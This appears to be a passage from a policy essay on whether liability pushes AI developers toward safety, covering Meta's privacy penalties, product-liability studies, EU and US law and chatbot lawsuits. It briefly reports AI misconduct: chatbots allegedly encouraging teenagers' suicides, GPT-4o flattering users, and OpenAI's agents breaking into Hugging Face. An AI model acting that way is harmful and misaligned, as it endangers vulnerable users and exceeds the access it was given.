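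New Mexico sued in 2021 over what Facebook had told people about their privacy. On 21 October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, or about $12,000 per inhabitant (Schuettler 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Jurors had counted more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer law. At up to $5,000 per violation, the penalties came to about $220 billion before the judge reduced the total (Smalley 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*).

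Meta says it will win on appeal. Its lawyers had argued for $3.4 billion at most, and Olson reports that legal experts expect a reduction. The appeal could take years, but the penalty grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, so a company that discounts future costs at 12% a year gains nothing by delaying payment now. The interest doesn't apply to the twelve years between the quiz and the judgment, during which Meta's annual revenue rose from $12.5 billion to $201 billion. According to its annual reports, Meta took in a little over $1 trillion from 2014 to 2025, and the penalty is about 2.4% of that.

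Discounting for the delay explains little of what Facebook did. At 12% a year, $25 billion in 2026 was worth about $6.4 billion in 2014, or half of Facebook's revenue that year. If its managers had known this bill was coming, they would surely have monitored quizzes more closely, but they had no reason to expect it. Even in 2026 the amount surprised Peter Ormerod, a law professor who told Schuettler that earlier settlements over Cambridge Analytica had been much lower. Meta's settlement with other states that August set aside only $459 million for the same scandal, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. One state with about 2 million people won more than fifty times as much. A developer trying to estimate the cost of a privacy failure would have struggled to get within a factor of ten.

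Most of that August settlement was about teenagers' mental health. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. A group of 29 states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in the second week of a trial (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The agreement was for up to $17.1 billion and covered 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, 2026, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*).

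Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and it may never pay the full amount. Roughly $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The guaranteed part comes in ten yearly instalments of about $1.17 billion, by PPC Land's reading of the agreement. In 2025, Meta took in that much revenue about every two days. At a 12% discount rate, the ten instalments are worth roughly $7.4 billion today, even if the first is due immediately. The last will arrive in the mid-2030s, when many of the teenagers involved will be over thirty.

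In a much smaller case, a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google in March 2026 after a five-week trial over social media addiction (Herrera, 2026, *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial*). Meta takes in that much in about 15 minutes. But the award may matter a good deal, because the states' settlement doesn't cover claims by individuals and school districts. Their lawyers can now cite the $6 million figure, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion.

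Meta added separate, more protected accounts for teenagers after the 2021 reports. The settlement also requires it to cap teenagers' daily use, limit their access at night, check users' ages and let an outside auditor inspect its systems. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement was "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". Orlando Weekly reported that Florida's attorney general, who refused to sign, called the payouts "peanuts".

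Steyer's claim is hard to test because Meta was also facing bad publicity, damaging evidence at the trial and a pending bill in California. The settlement also requires the new limits directly instead of leaving Meta to work out that they are worth the money. Under the settlement, Meta will extend the night-time block and tighten the daily cap if its competitors come under similar rules. This suggests that Meta takes the loss of teenagers to TikTok seriously, and unlike damages, that loss starts on the day a restriction comes in.

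AI developers may face legal costs sooner than Meta did. For years, a 1996 law called Section 230 protected Meta from many lawsuits over what its users posted. Olson reports that legal experts say the law doesn't cover what an AI model writes, so people harmed by a model may get into court more easily. They would still face the usual years of trials and appeals.

### Can investors charge the company sooner?

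If shareholders expect a court to make a company pay $10 billion in ten years, the company's market value should fall now by what that payment is worth today. Managers who hold shares would lose money at once, including any who plan to sell and leave next year. Lenders could charge more interest, and insurers could raise premiums. If this works well, the delay before the judgment would matter much less.

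New Mexico's lawyers asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. The judge awarded $25 billion and the shares traded 2% higher, Schuettler reports. They had also risen about 1% on the day of the August settlement, according to The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026).

Meta's quarterly results, published on the same day as the New Mexico ruling, made the cost of the August settlement highly visible. The company recorded a $9.89 billion charge in a single quarter, although it will pay the money over ten years. Operating profit fell by 37% but would have risen without the charge, according to the figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Yet the shares rose by as much as 7% after the results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats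 expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Investors seem to have treated the charge as a one-off and focused on the growth in advertising.

These rises don't prove that investors ignored the liability. A share price moves when news differs from what investors expected, so a large bill can raise it if they had feared a larger one. Before the August settlement, four of the states were expected to seek close to $200 billion, Verdict reported, citing Reuters. Suppose investors had put the chance of Meta paying that much at 15%, and otherwise expected it to pay nothing. They would have valued the company $30 billion lower. A $17 billion settlement would then have raised its value by $13 billion, or 0.9% of the $1.46 trillion market value given by Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*. That is close to the actual rise, but the 15%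 is invented, and the rise is equally consistent with investors never having given the case much thought.

A better test is how investors reacted when they first learned of the conduct. Facebook's shares fell by about 7% on the first day of trading after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, which took some $36 billion off the company's value. That was more than the federal fine and the New Mexico penalty combined, and it came eight years before the penalty. Some of the fall presumably reflected fears about new regulation and departing users, and the shares had recovered by the middle of May. Investors can clearly react quickly, but only to what they know about, and the quiz had started collecting data nearly four years before the story broke. Because the shares fall as soon as the news gets out, managers have another reason to keep it secret.

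*Event studies* apply this test to many companies at once. They measure how far a company's shares move when bad news comes out, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, examined 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies lost market value, but only about as much as they later paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so investors made the companies' losses arrive sooner but added little to them.

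Fraud gives a very different result. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that American authorities had pursued for misleading accounts, and estimated that the damage to a company's reputation was more than seven times its legal penalties. This is probably because a company that deceives investors needs them to trust it with more money, while one that pollutes a river can usually keep selling to customers who live elsewhere.

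Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly argues that for AI, market forces add to the pressure of liability when a product injures its buyers, but do too little to discourage catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if policymakers agreed with him about the remedy.) Together with the pollution study, this means that investors can make a legal cost arrive sooner but can't be relied on to create one. If the law charges a developer nothing for harming strangers, investors have little reason to value its shares less.

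A lower share price also has to matter to whoever runs the company. At Meta that is Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes. In October 2026 the company announced plans for a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without changing the voting structure, Xinhua reports. Shareholders have instead gone to court, suing Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders for $8 billion to make them personally bear the cost of Meta's privacy fines. The two sides settled in July 2025 without disclosing the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg and Meta reach settlement seeking $8 billion* (2025).

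Zuckerberg, however, owns roughly an eighth of Meta, so a $25 billion penalty would cost him about $3 billion on paper. He has run the company since 2004, so he made the decisions about user data and was still there when the penalty arrived. Managers who leave early may well be a problem elsewhere, but they can't be the main reason Facebook took so little care in 2014. The low odds of ever paying a penalty that large are a better explanation.

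## Did liability make other industries safer?

In the 1970s and 1980s, American makers of cars, small aircraft and vaccines had good reason to expect large bills for harm, unlike Facebook's managers in 2014. Courts had recently made these manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and more and more injured customers were suing them. If paying for harm makes companies more careful, accidents should have fallen faster as the payments rose.

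### Lawsuits multiplied and accident rates barely noticed

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collected the studies that had tested whether liability made products safer. None of the studies of particular products found that it did. Polinsky and Shavell weren't natural critics of liability, since both had helped build the theory of how damages encourage care.

| Product | What happened to liability | What happened to safety |
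|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' yearly costs for claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s |
| Cars | Lawsuits over unsafe designs grew between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | Makers went on selling essentially the same vaccine |

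Polinsky and Shavell's explanation is that liability adds only to the care companies already take for other reasons. A car maker whose cars catch fire loses customers, and a regulator may step in. Ford, for example, changed the Pinto's fuel tank, which was prone to explode in crashes, after bad publicity and pressure from NHTSA. It even modified older Pintos that the new federal standard didn't cover, although a court might have taken that as an admission of guilt. John Graham, who did the car study, examined the Pinto and four other cases in detail and concluded that liability hadn't been necessary for any of the safety improvements, though it had contributed to some and probably hastened others.

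Any safety that liability produces is also expensive. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits for many widely sold products.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the evidence was far too thin to support this conclusion. Graham had measured liability by counting cases in a legal database, and had counted deaths but not injuries. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products to generalise from, because planes that tend to crash don't sell and vaccine makers have few alternative designs. Lawsuits also strengthen the other two pressures, because they can reveal facts that journalists report and regulators act on. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives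 of large firms, which found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although the firms often couldn't tell what the courts wanted from them.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied to their critics in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, noting that the critics hadn't cited any study finding that product liability reduced accidents. They added that if lawsuits made the press and regulators more effective, accidents should have fallen as lawsuits multiplied.

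Both points are fair, but the studies are weak evidence. They mostly compare one period with another, without a similar industry where liability stayed the same, so other changes could have hidden an effect of liability. For example, the aircraft accident rate would probably have levelled off anyway once makers had fixed the easiest problems.

The studies also test only an *increase* in liability. Customers could already sue for negligence in the 1950s, and that threat may have prompted the cheapest and most useful precautions. Polinsky and Shavell find this implausible, because stricter liability should then have led to further precautions and fewer accidents. That doesn't follow if only minor precautions remained. The studies are decent evidence that a ninefold rise in payments adds little safety where customers and regulators are already watching closely, but much weaker evidence about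 what would happen with no liability at all.

### Taking liability away

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 came closer to an experiment. It ended a maker's liability for most planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. Annual sales of new small aircraft had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928, and the makers blamed lawsuits, some over planes they had built decades earlier. Makers faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and about 80 in 2001.

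Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes above and below the age limit, before and after the law, adjusting for each plane's age and model. Once owners lost the right to sue, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%. The drop was almost the same among planes that reached 18 after the law had passed. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, they found no drop. Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that the final version of the study put the fall at 13.6%.

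The fall in accidents when liability ended is weaker evidence against liability than it looks, because the makers can't have caused it. They had built these planes at least 18 years earlier. Instead, owners and pilots changed their behaviour. They retired some old planes and flew the rest much less at night. Accident data also suggest that they were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

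This fits Shavell's point that victims take less care if they expect compensation, though it seems unlikely that pilots try harder not to crash because their families can no longer sue Cessna. A simpler explanation is that people flew less. Helland and Tabarrok measured accidents per registered plane, so planes that weren't flown counted as safe. The result is also weaker in their narrowest comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, where the drop was about 15% but too imprecise to rule out chance. The AI equivalent of the pilot is a business that gives an agent free access to its own files, whereas a stranger whose bank account the agent empties never chose to use it.

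Liability may have made flying more dangerous in another way before 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that makers' legal costs drove up the price of new planes and cut sales by 90%, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots also switched to home-built planes, which crash more often. Liability probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sales, since small planes are a luxury that people stop buying in a recession. But legal costs can keep people using more dangerous products by making safer ones expensive, which matters for any new technology that replaces something worse. If damages made driverless taxis too expensive, for instance, many of their passengers would go back to human drivers.

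American military hospitals offer a better test of how potential defendants respond to liability. During the period studied, active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families could, and so could active-duty patients the military sent to civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups. It also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

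When patients couldn't sue, inpatient spending was about 5% lower and doctors ordered 22% less diagnostic testing. Deaths and hospital readmissions were not measurably higher. Doctors do respond to liability, but much of their response seems to have been ordering tests that didn't help.

The two economists call their evidence "suggestive", and there are reasons for caution. Military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering an extra test. Active-duty patients are also unusually healthy, and few of them would die in hospital anyway. A small harm from missed diagnoses could easily escape notice. (Whether AI developers would also buy precautions mainly for show is a question for "Could visible costs lead developers to the wrong precautions?")

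### Safer designs

Accident rates depend partly on how carefully people use existing technology. AI safety also depends heavily on methods that nobody has invented yet, so it matters whether liability encourages companies to look for them.

In October 2009, a large medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had set up its CT scanner wrongly a year earlier. The New York Times ran more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents. Regulators found that the scanner makers had broken no rules, and courts held that the makers owed the patients nothing.

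The makers responded anyway. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents on radiation safety with patents on other aspects of the same kind of equipment, such as image quality. They report in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that safety patents more than doubled relative to the others between 2005–09 and 2010–15. The major makers also revived a slow, long-shelved method of building images that could cut the dose by up to 80% or 90%. Before the accidents, doctors had mostly asked for sharper and faster scans, and surveys showed that they underestimated how much radiation their patients received.

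The accidents changed what customers wanted even though the makers paid no damages. This is good evidence that publicity can be powerful, but more patents don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. Patients could also still sue the hospitals, so some of the hospitals' new interest in safer scanners may have come from liability. Galasso and Luo found a similar effect in another study. When American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell relative to other states, most of all in the fields where patients sue most often. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have more reason to buy devices that help them avoid mistakes. An AI deployer that pays for its chatbot's errors might similarly look for a more reliable model.

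Very high liability costs can also reduce research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using the cost of their liability insurance to measure the risk of lawsuits. When liability costs were low to moderate, companies with higher costs introduced more new products and spent more on research. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to the size of the business by 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative.

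Suppose, for example, that a product earns its maker $50 million a year before damages. The maker can halve the damages it expects to pay by spending $10 million a year on research that leads to a safer design.

| Expected yearly damages, old design | Profit with the old design | Profit with the safer design | Best choice for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | $35 million | Keep the old design |
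| $40 million | $10 million | $20 million | Pay for the research |
| $100 million | Loss of $50 million | Loss of $10 million | Stop selling the product |

The research pays if expected damages are between $20 million and $80 million. Below that range, it would save too little in damages to cover its cost, and above it, the maker does better to drop both the product and the research. Dropping the product may be the right result if it really does $100 million of harm a year, but the public loses a useful product if courts are charging far more than the harm or punishing the maker for accidents it couldn't have prevented.

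Viscusi and Moore found that the link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were redesigning what they sold. But the study compared companies and was not a natural experiment, and makers of hazardous products may do more research for other reasons. Viscusi later warned in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* that a new product can be safer than the one it replaces and still injure people in unfamiliar ways. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, companies have a reason to stick with the old product.

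Medical implants show what can happen at the top of the range. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had only supplied Vitek with a polymer. DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other suppliers followed. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers lost suppliers as a result, though they had nothing to do with the jaw implants. In one survey, about 60% of polymer suppliers refused to deal with implant makers, mostly for fear of lawsuits.

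Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices, whose suppliers hadn't changed their policies. Patenting of implants ended up about 35% lower than if it had kept pace with patenting of those other devices. Some of the missing implants would presumably have been dangerous. But according to Brookings, Galasso and Luo think patients also lost many good ones, because suppliers couldn't tell safe implant makers from unsafe ones and earned so little from implants that leaving the market was easier than finding out. A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model is in much the same position when one of its customers is a small medical start-up. If it faced lawsuits like those against DuPont, it might well stop selling to the whole medical market.

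Ordinary lawsuits against a product's own maker seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, a period with 37 large groups of lawsuits covering 215,483 cases. While a company faced one of these groups, typically for about seven years, it introduced new products of the type in dispute about 40% more slowly. Its patenting and the rate at which it introduced other products did not change. The slowdown ended soon after the litigation did, and products released afterwards had fewer and less serious problems.

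This is the most encouraging result for liability in any of these industries, but it is not proof. Lawsuits tend to follow unusually bad products, so the next product would probably have been better even without them. The lawsuits also brought publicity, and the CT scanner example shows how much publicity can do by itself.

### Data breaches

Cybersecurity is the closest technological precedent for AI. The product is software, attackers keep changing their methods, and one failure can hurt millions of people who never dealt with the company responsible. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the history of cybersecurity to warn against relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. Companies have faced lawsuits over data breaches and bought insurance against them for about two decades, yet large breaches are still routine.

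The Equifax breach shows the trouble with the lawsuits. In 2017 the credit-reporting company failed to fix a known flaw in its software, and hackers took personal data on about 147 million Americans, few of whom had chosen to do business with it. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, less than $5 for each person affected.

Most people affected by a breach can't prove they lost more than that. A thief may use a stolen identity number years later or never, and may have got it from a different breach. Federal courts require a concrete injury, so they have thrown out many claims from people whose data nobody had yet misused. The company that wrote the faulty software usually avoids liability too, because its licence disclaims responsibility and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

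It is also hard to say what a careful company should have done. Attackers move on when a defence becomes common, so last year's evidence about which precautions work goes stale. A court then struggles to define reasonable care. (A lawsuit can also give a company reason to write down as little as possible about what went wrong, and the next section but one returns to this.)

In principle, insurers could fill the gap. An insurer that has to pay for breaches can inspect its customers, charge the careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But a company with insurance has less reason to be careful, so the insurer has to do this fairly well just to offset that effect. Critics of the idea, including Schwarcz in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, have collected examples of insurers falling short. As Trout summarises them, some insurers charged too little to win customers, and some encouraged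 box-ticking or hiding information to avoid liability.

Insurers have had one success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness about cyberattacks with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. It was an unusually good precaution for insurers to insist on because it is cheap, stops a common kind of attack, and is easy for them to check. There is no obvious equivalent yet for an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

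The history of data breaches is a fair test of liability as American courts apply it, but not of what liability could do if companies paid the full cost of a breach. Equifax paid far less than that. Weil and other supporters of stricter liability for AI could reasonably say that cybersecurity needed more liability and never got it, but they would still have to explain how a court could trace and measure the harm.

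Insurers may not inspect AI companies or their customers at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. A company without cover has more reason to be careful, since it would pay for any harm itself, but it also has no insurer checking its work.

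### Which precedents fit which AI harms

Nearly all the evidence that liability adds little comes from products that injured the people who bought or used them. Polinsky and Shavell, like Trout, think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, such as people hit by a pizza parlour's delivery cars, because harming strangers rarely reduces a company's sales. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion. But none of the experiments above isolates harm to strangers, so this part of the case rests more on the lack of other pressures than on measured results.

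Frequency matters because companies, courts and insurers all learn from accidents. The small aircraft that Helland and Tabarrok studied had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, which is plenty of data for an insurer to work with. The implant suppliers had no such record, and they abandoned the market when the lawsuits came.

Harms are easiest to trace when someone has to report them. American regulators kept some reports of medical device failures out of their public database between 1999 and 2019. Galasso and Luo found that public access to such reports significantly affected the chance of a lawsuit, presumably because lawyers search the database for cases.

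| AI harm | Who is hurt | How often | Can the victim trace it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi hits a pedestrian | Stranger | Regularly, in a large fleet | Yes | The pizza parlour's delivery cars |
| A chatbot gives its user dangerous advice | Customer | Often | Usually, from the saved conversation | Cars and other consumer products |
| A diagnostic system misleads a doctor | Customer's patient | Fairly often | Sometimes, but the doctor shares the blame | CT scanners |
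| A thief uses AI to steal a bank login | Stranger | Often | Hardly ever | Data breaches |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers | Stranger | Occasionally | Only if someone keeps the logs and checks them | Data breaches, with a better-equipped victim |
| An AI-assisted attack kills thousands of people | Strangers | Never so far | Unclear | None |

Liability could add the most to safety for the driverless taxi, and probably for the rogue agent too. The agent's victim is a company with lawyers, system records and measurable losses, which most victims of the Equifax breach did not have. For chatbots, publicity may create much of the incentive to improve safety, provided users hear about the danger and can switch to a safer product. Suing over a stolen login would fail in most cases, however strict the law.

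None of this evidence covers the mass-casualty attack. Car makers, device makers and Equifax's insurers could learn from earlier accidents, and most of the companies could pay for the accidents they caused.

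## What do AI developers pay for today, and what has it changed?

The largest known payment over how an AI model was built is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid authors and publishers after copying their books. Families who blame a chatbot for a child's death have received undisclosed sums. Most other claims against AI developers are still in court, and outside Europe judges are mostly applying law that predates the technology.

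### Europe's new rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* requires manufacturers to pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product. The heise online article *EU directive* explains that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and most people use AI models through the cloud. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier models stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software, although a big enough update might count as a new product.

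The injured person still has to prove a defect, a loss and a link between them. But several provisions make this easier when the product is as hard to understand as an AI model:

- Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the company must hand over the relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
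- A company that can still update its software remains liable for defects that appear after release, including those that a safety update would have fixed.
- The company can't escape by contract, and it doesn't owe less because someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

All of this should raise the share of harms that lead to payment, but the directive covers only a narrow range of harms. Only people can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. A chatbot user with a diagnosed breakdown could sue. Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, could not, because it is a company. Someone who lost her savings to an AI-assisted thief probably couldn't either, because her loss is purely financial.

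A developer also owes nothing if it can prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a generous defence in a field where models keep surprising the people who build them. But a company gains nothing by failing to look, because the defence fails if anyone could have found the defect, even if the company didn't.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of the remaining harms. It would have made it easier to sue for carelessness, again by forcing companies to disclose evidence and by presuming a causal link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for lost money or unfair treatment by an algorithm therefore still depend on the national laws of the EU's 27 member countries.

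National courts can go further than the directive. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers, but the court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

That seems right, because the person who could check the AI's output is often not the person who gets hurt. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, making the user pay works by getting the user to check. But when a Google summary falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, he had no way of making strangers check it. He is suing Google in Ontario.

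Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries if it stands. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them. Applying that rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year, he estimates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, which is too high because not every search produces a summary. Suppose the true figure is a tenth of that, or about 50 billion mistakes a year, and one in a million leads to a payment of €1,000. Google would owe €50 million, which its parent company takes in every hour and a quarter or so. An order to stop publishing false summaries would hurt Google far more than damages on that scale.

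### American law

In the United States, injured people still rely mostly on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. In 2024 courts usually declined to call software a product, but they have since become more willing to apply product liability law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a product liability claim against Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a general move by courts toward treating chatbots as products rather than speech.

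Section 230, the law that protected Meta for years, is less likely to help a company whose model writes its own answers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots, while VandeHei and Allen call this only "likely". The more cautious claim is probably better, because higher courts can overturn an early ruling, and a settlement ends the case before they can review it. A summary that closely paraphrases a single web page would also be a harder case than an accusation the model invented.

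The senators in the Law360 report, who met on 30 September 2026, want AI companies to face more liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect AI developers from civil suits when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI, provided the developers publish how the system works and where it fails.

The RISE Act has some basis in economics. De Chiara and colleagues showed that making the doctor pay for harm gives the developer the right incentive if the doctor can see how safe the product is, and the bill offers developers immunity in return for disclosing this. But a published document would have to cover the failures that matter to the doctor's patients, including rare ones, and developers often don't know about those themselves.

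In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order threatens statutes written specifically for AI more than claims under ordinary negligence law, which doesn't mention AI.

### Teenagers and chatbots

In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused him. More families then sued. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled the families' cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount. Google, a co-defendant with close ties to Character.AI, joined the settlement.

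The best-known case against OpenAI began on 26 August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Other families and users filed seven more suits in one day that November. Stan reports that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026.

Both companies changed their products quickly.

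| Date | Pressure on the company | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI, with wide press coverage | Almost at once, Character.AI announces a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline and tighter limits on what minors see |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| Late August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children, and the Raines sue OpenAI a day later | OpenAI announces plans for parental controls, and launches them on 29 September |
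| September and October 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about companion chatbots, more families sue Character.AI, California passes a law on such chatbots, and two senators propose keeping minors off them | On 29 October, Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

Neither company had paid any publicly known damages over these deaths when it made these changes. The prospect of damages may still have influenced them, since Weil argued that companies respond to the liability they expect. But so much else happened in the same weeks that the timing can't show whether it did. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It probably wouldn't have mentioned the lawsuits even if they had influenced the decision, because the families' lawyers would have quoted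 that as an admission.

Character.AI responded to its first lawsuit with a pop-up and some filters. It stopped minors from chatting freely only a year later, after much more pressure from officials. Even then, it gave up only a small part of its business. Harrison Dupré estimates that at least 2.1 million of the roughly 21 million users whose data the company later offered for sale, or about a tenth, were minors.

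OpenAI had an unusual reason to listen to officials in the autumn of 2025, because it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan for a new corporate structure. Their approval was the closest thing OpenAI had to a permit. Investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the plan, so OpenAI could lose a great deal of money within weeks if the two officials refused. They wrote to OpenAI about the deaths ten days after the Raines sued, and allowed the restructuring in October, after OpenAI had made commitments on safety.

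Customers pushed OpenAI both to fix GPT-4o and to keep it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model within days because users complained that it flattered them absurdly. In August, it replaced GPT-4o, but so many users missed the model that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers almost immediately. The Raines and several other families blame GPT-4o, but customers who enjoy a product have little reason to consider what it does to a lonely teenager. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

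State governments have since started suing too, and Florida became the first to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while suppressing internal warnings about its dangers. The penalties could run into the billions, according to Stan, and the state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability would follow a manager to a new job, unlike a fine on the company.

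### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, about nine months after settling with the families. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). If the lawsuits had destroyed the company, other developers would have a strong reason to be more careful.

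The company's accounts suggest that it went bankrupt because it spent more on computing than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the figures, which 404 Media first reported from the bankruptcy documents. Character.AI's total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and, after two years of cutting costs, still spent about $7 million a month in 2026. Even its peak revenue would have fallen about $1.7 million a month short of the 2026 computing bill, before it paid any staff or lawyers. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

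*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Lawsuits could also have hurt it indirectly, by scaring off investors and advertisers or by making it turn away minors. But a company losing this much money has to keep raising more, and its rivals did so while facing lawsuits of their own.

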